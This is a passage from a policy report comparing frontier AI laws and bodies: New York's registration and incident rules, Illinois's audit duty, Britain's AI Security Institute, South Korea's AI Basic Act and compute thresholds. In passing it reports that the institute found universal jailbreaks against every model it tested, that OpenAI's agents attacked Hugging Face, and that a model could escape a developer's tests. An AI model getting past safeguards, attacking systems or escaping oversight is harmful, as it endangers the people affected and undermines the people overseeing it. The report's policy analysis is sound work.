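From 1 January, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The act gives the office no grounds for refusing a developer that files a complete statement and pays, so the requirement is a registration rather than a licence. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the details change. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, which comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

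The register's main value may be the list of filers, which the office must publish. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders often have to guess which companies the threshold covers. A published list would show which companies accept that they are covered and make it easier to ask about any that are missing. The state opened its registration portal in November. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would pursue a company that failed to register, The Paypers reports.

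A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Hochul's announcement mentioned only the first trigger. Without the second, a developer could delay the report by delaying its own conclusion. As in California, a smaller frontier developer that fails to report faces no fine under the act.

Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as in California. Under current guidance, these are due 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Incident reports are also confidential, but from 2028 the office will publish anonymised information about them in an annual report.

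### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will register with the state's existing emergency management agency rather than a new office, and report incidents to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The act also requires an outside audit, the first state frontier AI law to do so.

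The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

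Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, but nobody has yet settled equivalent ones for frontier AI. The act requires an auditor to determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and publication, which requires a developer to follow its own framework. An auditor can therefore approve a company that kept weak promises, and does not have to judge whether a model is safe. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit covers it only as far as the developer's framework does.

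The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may withhold trade secrets and security details. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters expected officials to obtain some of them. However, it gives officials no express right to demand one.

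Registration and incident reporting under the Illinois law begin at the start of 2027, which most summaries, including The Paypers', give as the date the law takes effect. The duty to publish and follow a framework does not begin until 2028, on the same day as the audit duty. The first auditors will therefore have little compliance with Illinois law to examine, although the frameworks themselves will be two years old because California law required them earlier. The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

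| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Public register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
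| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The votes do not show which companies lobbied privately against the audit. They do show that an audit duty can pass with support from both parties, eight months after California's legislators removed one from their own bill.

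Several things probably made compulsory audits easier to enact in Illinois. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. Companies already had to write frameworks for California, so the audit was the only large addition. The leading developers are based elsewhere, so a threat to leave the state is less worrying. The audit costs Illinois very little, because developers pay the auditors and cover the agency's expenses through fees.

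### The federal order against state AI laws

A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. It also threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and Government Technology reported that broadband funding was at risk.

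An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation authorized by statute, or a court ruling. The task force was to argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce and violate the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*.

The commerce argument looks weak against these three laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. Like the pork ban, the frontier laws treat local and out-of-state producers the same, and New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

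The First Amendment argument is more serious because the laws compel companies to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. States can reply that a safety framework describes a company's own tests and precautions, which is closer to a product warning than to an opinion on a political controversy. But a framework also contains judgements about disputed risks, so this reply may not succeed.

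All three laws are still in place despite the order. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York passed its amendment after the order, and Illinois enacted a new law. Lawyers writing in late November still expected New York's to take effect on time. These three states are a biased sample because all have Democratic governors who gain politically from defying Trump. The order may have discouraged other states from passing a law.

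It is also hard to tell whether the order weakened the RAISE Act. Hochul announced her agreement with legislators a week after the order, but the industry had been asking for changes since June. The most important cuts were to the provisions that made the bill stricter than California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said at the signing that New York had defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop the bill.

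### Protection in numbers, or an invitation to Congress

Copying helps protect the state laws. If New York repealed its act, OpenAI would still have to publish a framework for California and, from 2028, hire an auditor for Illinois, so it has less reason to fund a campaign for repeal in one state. The three states also belong to different federal appeals circuits, so an appeals court ruling against the California law would not bind judges in New York or Illinois. But the Supreme Court could settle the matter for all three, and because the laws share wording, an argument that succeeds against one would probably succeed against the others.

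The three laws are similar enough that they conflict very little. A developer can satisfy all of them by reporting within 72 hours, registering in two states and paying for one audit. This also weakens the complaint a White House official made to Spangler in September, that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's move towards California's text for reducing the patchwork. Illinois also barred its own cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

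But the similarity between the state laws also makes a federal replacement easier to write. Congress can begin from a text that three legislatures have approved and the largest companies already follow. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a bipartisan House draft already uses the states' shared definition of a frontier model. Each state's additions also give developers more to gain from a single national law. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, mainly because of what it adds.

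The state laws leave room for federal rules. New York's office may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system, as long as the office receives copies. Illinois accepts compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require equivalent audits. The White House Accord would not qualify, because it has no duty to report incidents. When he signed the Illinois bill, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

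A federal law could override the state statutes while keeping most of their duties, and many state officials would consider that a success. The shared duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents are the most likely to survive, since companies already operate under them. New York's office and the Illinois audit are more likely to be dropped because each exists in only one of the three states. Congress could leave both out and still claim to have adopted the states' common standard.

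## Britain and South Korea: an institute without a law and a law with a grace period

California and New York passed laws imposing duties on developers before hiring people able to evaluate a frontier model. Britain hired such people first. Its AI Security Institute has tested dozens of models, but no British law requires developers to submit models for testing. South Korea, like the American states, passed a law first, but then promised not to impose fines under it for at least a year.

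### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. In November, when Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Critics thought it might slow innovation or repeat work the companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. The institute had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. That month it published its first results, which covered five models that were already public.

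Labour won the election that July and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists would study the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

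The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about eight times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million, nearly twice the existing annual funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

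Developers let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to minister Kanishka Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That December it published an overview of its results, which the science and technology department summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, but they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

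No statute mentions Britain's institute. It is a team inside a government department, so ministers can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament. It has no power to demand models, documents or answers.

### The missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A draft bill due at the end of 2024 and a consultation due in autumn 2025 had still not appeared by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK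 Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under him by September.

When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That policy is reasonable for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it does little about a model that escapes from a developer's own tests, before anyone has put it to a use that a regulator supervises.

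In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The next month Narayan, by then the AI minister, said that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked him in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

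A government cybersecurity bill before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering adding AI incidents to it. But Polo points out that the duty might fall on the victims, such as a hospital or a water company, and not on the developer whose model carried out the attack.

Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, has introduced a much stronger bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI and restrict its "precursors". The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Backbench bills rarely pass without government support, which this one lacks.

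On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open about risks and work with the institute on new standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises to pass the cybersecurity bill but mentions no bill on frontier models.

### Losing access in September 2026

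In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite a voluntary agreement at Sunak's summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Relations then improved, and in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

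On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

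The institute had no legal remedy, so the government lobbied. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute could test the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and executives talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

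A statute would help against a company that preferred not to cooperate. It would help less in a case like this one, because a developer that received a British order to share a model and an American order to withhold it would probably obey the government that can shut it down at home. In September, though, the US government made only a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given the companies a reason to refuse it.

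Models that developers keep for themselves are a harder problem. In a letter that Burnham made public on 30 November, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Inc. Russia's summary of the letter adds that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, may never release some of them, and set their own limits on risk, which outsiders often can't check. Much of the letter's evidence about automated research came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to share. The institute's response is a set of draft standards, which will also be voluntary.

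ControlAI wants the government to make the institute an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow frontier AI law but argues that a regulatory role would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted technical body. That risk is real, since developers tell testers things they would not tell an inspector. But Parliament could require developers to give the institute access and have a separate regulator enforce that duty. Developers might still become more guarded, but they would face consequences for refusing access.

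### Why the institute has survived

Since 2023 the institute has survived a change of governing party, another change of prime minister, a new name and the closure of its parent department. Burnham split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The department had lasted little more than three years, although it had a cabinet minister and far more money than the institute.

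The institute's usefulness to ministers probably explains most of the difference. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute tested it and found a large advance in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Within about a week, the government cited that result in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Burnham based his November warning on the institute's letter. Few prime ministers would close a team that gives them information about American companies that they can't get elsewhere.

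The institute also faces little opposition, because it can't impose burdens on anyone. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked for the institute's budget to grow, and *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the extra £120 million a welcome win. CAISI has the same protection. A frontier AI law would weaken it, because a regulator with the power to delay a product would immediately lose some of the industry's goodwill.

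Its expertise is the most fragile of these protections, since staff with experience at leading AI companies can easily find other jobs. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Without a statute, the institute also has no legally defined duties to Parliament. In September 2026 the chair of the business committee complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet its members.

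### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea's AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). The presidency changed parties between those dates, but this was a mild test of the law's durability because the new president's party already held the majority in the parliament that passed it.

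The act is mainly industrial policy. Officials say about 80% of its provisions promote the AI industry. The rest require labels on AI-generated content, set duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and nuclear power, and set safety duties for "high-performance" models. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces all these requirements. The act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which Britain's institute still lacks.

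The safety duties for high-performance models start at 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure California and New York use. A decree sets the number, so the government can change it without a new act. According to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), the developer of a covered model must manage its risks from development onwards and submit safety reports. The EU's legal safety duties for frontier models had begun to apply five months earlier, though South Korean officials called theirs the world's first.

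Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said in January that officials would consider a model's technical level and other conditions, as well as the compute threshold, when deciding whether it is "high-performance". He added that no model in South Korea or abroad met all the conditions, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). Outside estimates already put a few American models, including xAI's Grok 4, above 10^26 operations. Either the extra conditions excluded those models or the ministry had no compute figures that it trusted. There is no public record of the ministry finding a covered model since, although developers have released several much stronger generations.

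The first South Korean model above the threshold may be one that the ministry has funded. In 2027 the ministry will start a project to build a national frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment, including 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). If each chip performed 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, a cautious assumption for that generation, the cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The ministry would then have to decide whether its safety rules apply to its own project.

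### The grace period

For at least a year from January 2026, the ministry will not investigate companies or impose fines under the act, and it may extend this period. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that even after that, the ministry can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. New York's office could charge a developer the same amount for going three weeks without a disclosure statement.

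The duties already apply. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo stresses in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the government has suspended only the penalties. A developer could therefore be breaking the law now, but a ministry that does not investigate is unlikely to find out.

The best argument for the delay is that small firms were not ready. Mok (2026) reports in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* that 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed by South Korea's Startup Alliance had no system for complying. This is a good reason to go slowly on the rules for labels and high-impact AI. It hardly applies to the duties tied to the 10^26 compute threshold, which can affect only very rich developers, most of which already write safety frameworks for California and the EU.

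So far, the ministry has dealt mostly with labelling. Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that by September, 212 of the 461 online questions to its help desk concerned transparency duties. Companies had requested only about ten rulings on whether their system was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026). The article also quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, saying that South Korea is in no position to slow down.

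Legislators proposed nine amendments to the act in about six weeks over the summer, and one responds to the gap at the frontier. It comes from the opposition People Power Party and would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that in November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That decision makes repeal unlikely and further revision very likely.

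### Expertise without authority, authority without use

| Stage | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | No frontier AI law | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 |
| In force | No duties on developers | Since January 2026, with fines suspended |
| Staffed | Over 100 technical staff in the institute | Ministry, help desk and safety institute |
| Used | Regular tests, by agreement | No known covered model, investigation or fine |

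Britain has had more effect on frontier models so far than South Korea, because its testers find weaknesses that developers can fix before release. The risk for Britain is that its institute has expertise but no authority. In September 2026, the institute still had its money and staff but could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. The risk for South Korea is that its legal authority goes unused or has little effect. The ministry could go years without finding a model that meets the law's conditions, or could fine a company too little to matter to it.

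South Korea's problem looks easier to fix in theory. The ministry can let the grace period end in January 2027, and the government can rewrite the decree's conditions without a vote in parliament, though it would need one to raise fines. But a new decree would not supply people who can judge a safety report, and Britain took about three years to build its team. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons could pass a short law on access in months. Two prime ministers have so far chosen not to, and the institute's good relations with developers make that choice easier because ministers can point to tests already under way.

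## How fixed compute thresholds age, and what could replace them

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU sets its threshold at 10^25. Both numbers date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The largest known training run now uses more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-4's, but none of these governments has changed its number.

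### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers chose compute because developers know in advance how much they will use, and because a compute threshold spares small firms. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, officials can also check compute more easily than most alternatives. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. Officials can't detect, restrict or measure an algorithm in these ways.

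The specific numbers were less well justified. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models to be especially dangerous above 10^26 operations. American legislators followed Biden's executive order in setting their thresholds, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, but a threshold chosen for that purpose works for about one generation.

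### How many models are above the thresholds

The research institute Epoch AI lists models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. By about the middle of 2025, the list had 33 entries, plus 22 models that might belong on it. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

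Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its estimates for 2027 range from about 10 models in the cautious scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

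Epoch counts only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users, so the true totals are higher, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. It also counts a model and its later variants as one, so a law that treated each variant as a new model would cover many more.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It was already the record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after September 2025, the largest run would now be over 3 × 10^27. The record has probably stood because developers stopped publishing the details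 of larger runs.

Data center capacity is another sign of how far the 10^25 threshold has fallen behind. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected another to be able to repeat it over 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

These figures count models, but a regulator's workload depends more on the number of developers above a threshold, which grows more slowly. Ten models from Google do not take ten times the supervision of one, because the same safety framework and staff cover them all. Nobody seems to have forecast the number of developers as carefully as the number of models.

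### A fixed threshold and a moving one

Suppose the largest training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations in the first year and grows fivefold a year. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations starts at a fifth of the largest run. Suppose also that each year developers release 2 models trained with at least 1/5 of the compute of that year's largest run, 6 with between 1/25 and 1/5, 10 with between 1/125 and 1/25, and 14 with between 1/625 and 1/125. These counts are invented, but they give totals close to Epoch's median forecast.

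| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | Indexed threshold (a fifth of the largest run) | New models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 10^26 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8 | 10 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 18 | 28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 32 | 60 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 2 |

The fixed threshold goes from two models to more than two dozen in two years. The exact growth rate makes little difference. The time a fixed threshold takes to fall a further factor of 100 behind the largest run is

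years = log(100) / log(yearly growth)

which gives 2.9 years at fivefold growth, 3.3 at fourfold and 2.6 at sixfold. Raising the threshold once doesn't help for long either. At fivefold growth, a tenfold increase buys about 17 months.

An indexed threshold stays at a set fraction of the largest run, so it keeps covering about two new models a year. A top-N rule would cover, for example, the developers of the five largest models, which would fix the regulator's workload. Under either rule, a developer can calculate its own compute but can't know whether it is above a fifth of the largest run, or in the top five, unless its rivals disclose theirs. Someone would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold in advance.

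Indexing also has a problem in principle. It makes sense if the danger lies in being at the frontier, where a model may do things no one has seen before. It makes much less sense for a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because a model that can give such help doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. By the fourth year in the table, an indexed threshold would no longer cover a model that was the largest in the world three years earlier.

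### What training compute leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Estimates of this gain range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in 1.4 to 3.9 years. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more small models that can do what once seemed alarming. Because training runs are also growing, it covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) warned California's expert group that a threshold could make both errors at once.

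OpenAI's o1 raised a different problem when it appeared in September 2024, the same month as the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and it did better the longer it worked on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini took less than 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below even the EU's threshold.

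Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that training after the main run, which includes reinforcement learning, had grown from about 1% of total compute to between 10% and 20%. They count only the main run as training compute, so part of their criticism of compute thresholds does not apply to SB 53, which also counts the later stages. Their remaining point is that reinforcement learning may add more capability per operation, so a given total may be a weaker guide to capability than it used to be.

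The second is the computation a model uses while answering, which training thresholds don't count. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's rules, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach and found that none of them addresses it. The same trained model can be much more capable for a user who pays for a day of its work than for one who pays for a minute. Developers can also run hundreds of copies of a small model together, and a law based on each model's training compute treats the group as no more dangerous than one copy.

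Total training compute is hard to define for a model that derives from another. New York counts the original model's compute when a company fine-tunes it, but dropped its rule on distilled models. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model owes its ability to the covered one, but none of the covered model's compute went into training it. They also ask how to count a run that fails halfway and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after release. Legislators can answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, so a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

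Regulators also depend on developers' own compute figures. In his paper on hardware, Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check them. Outside estimates are too rough to settle a close case. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for models whose true figures it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold in the American state laws.

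Self-reporting is a weak check because a developer near a compute threshold has a reason to arrange its training, or its accounting, to stay below it. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a better check, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres. Chips that securely count their own operations could also provide a better check, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take about four more years before enough of them were in use.

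### The case for keeping a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. Ansari reaches the same position in *Beyond Training* after reviewing the critics, and calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Erben and colleagues, whose work he describes as the most detailed technical defence, would raise the EU figure to 10^26 and review it periodically.

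A compute threshold can cover models that don't matter or miss ones that do. The harm from covering too many depends on the duties the threshold triggers. If developers only have to publish a short report that they mostly write anyway, a few dozen unnecessary reports do little harm. But a yearly audit or a wait for approval could keep a small company out of the market. A threshold that seems harmless in a disclosure law can therefore become a serious problem when legislators later attach heavier duties to it.

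The second error is worse for safety, but it has so far been limited because the companies that train the most capable small models also train the largest ones. OpenAI, for example, made both o1 and o1-mini, so a law that puts duties on a developer once any of its models crosses the threshold can still cover the small model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold drawn today. The threshold fails badly only if a company that has never trained a very large model produces a dangerous one, and efficiency gains make that more likely each year.

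### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing the compute threshold with a test of the company. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open whether the duties on these developers should be light or heavy.

They think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise whole banks because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its processes fail. A widely used AI model likewise faces new attacks all the time, and its safety depends on how the developer responds.

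Some of the worst risks also have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. A duty tied to a model's release would not cover either. A company-wide duty would also avoid arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one, since the developer could report at regular intervals on everything it has trained or deployed.

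The obvious way to avoid such a law would be to split the spending among several companies. But courts and regulators already have rules for treating related companies as one, for example in banking and employment law, and there are so few frontier developers that regulators would notice if one suddenly split into five. The definition of covered research looks like a bigger weakness, because it depends on whether the work aims at models that can reason about as well as a typical person. Most large developers would meet that description today, but a company with good lawyers could argue that much of its spending was on something narrower.

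Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their proposed test, which is based on spending, will miss dangerous capabilities that spread to many small developers. They say that they have no very good answer, and that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They argue that if capabilities did spread this way, society would have to rely partly on better defences, and frontier companies would still need their own rules.

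They also expect a spending test to need changing less often than a compute threshold. That is probably right, since Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware for the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year, compared with roughly fivefold for the compute itself. But a fixed $1 billion threshold will still cover more and more companies as budgets grow. Banking regulation, which supplied the model for this idea, had the same problem with its $50 billion threshold.

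### Capability tests and designation

A capability test directly measures the abilities that worry people, so it can cover a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute to train it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses one for cyberattack capabilities, and Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would also define a frontier model by what it can do, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

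But capability tests come late, since capabilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts also disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. This would be especially damaging now, when most of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers' own tests. A government can avoid this problem by running the tests itself, but it would need access to every model that might qualify.

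Designation by officials, which the EU allows for models below its compute threshold, is the most flexible method because officials can respond to a surprising model within weeks. But its accuracy depends on the officials' information, and it leaves room for favouritism unless the law sets out criteria and a right to appeal.

| Trigger | Covers best | Tends to miss | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
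| Training compute | The largest new models | Small, efficient models and heavy computation during use | Before training |
| Revenue | Companies with large AI sales | Rich laboratories that sell little | After the financial year |
| Research spending | Large laboratories, with or without sales | Cheap but capable models | From the budget |
| Capability test | Dangerous models of any size | Dangers that nobody tests for | Once a model exists |
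| Designation | Models that officials notice | Models that they don't | After an investigation |

Most recent proposals combine several of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a bipartisan House draft adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer, which the state laws base on compute alone. Requiring developers to meet every test protects small firms but lets an efficient newcomer escape. If meeting any one test is enough, the law covers that newcomer but also more companies that pose little risk. A sensible compromise is to apply routine duties to developers that meet both a compute test and a company-size test, and to let officials designate an exceptional model that meets neither. Such designations would be rare, so they need not burden ordinary start-ups.

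### The dispute over 10^25

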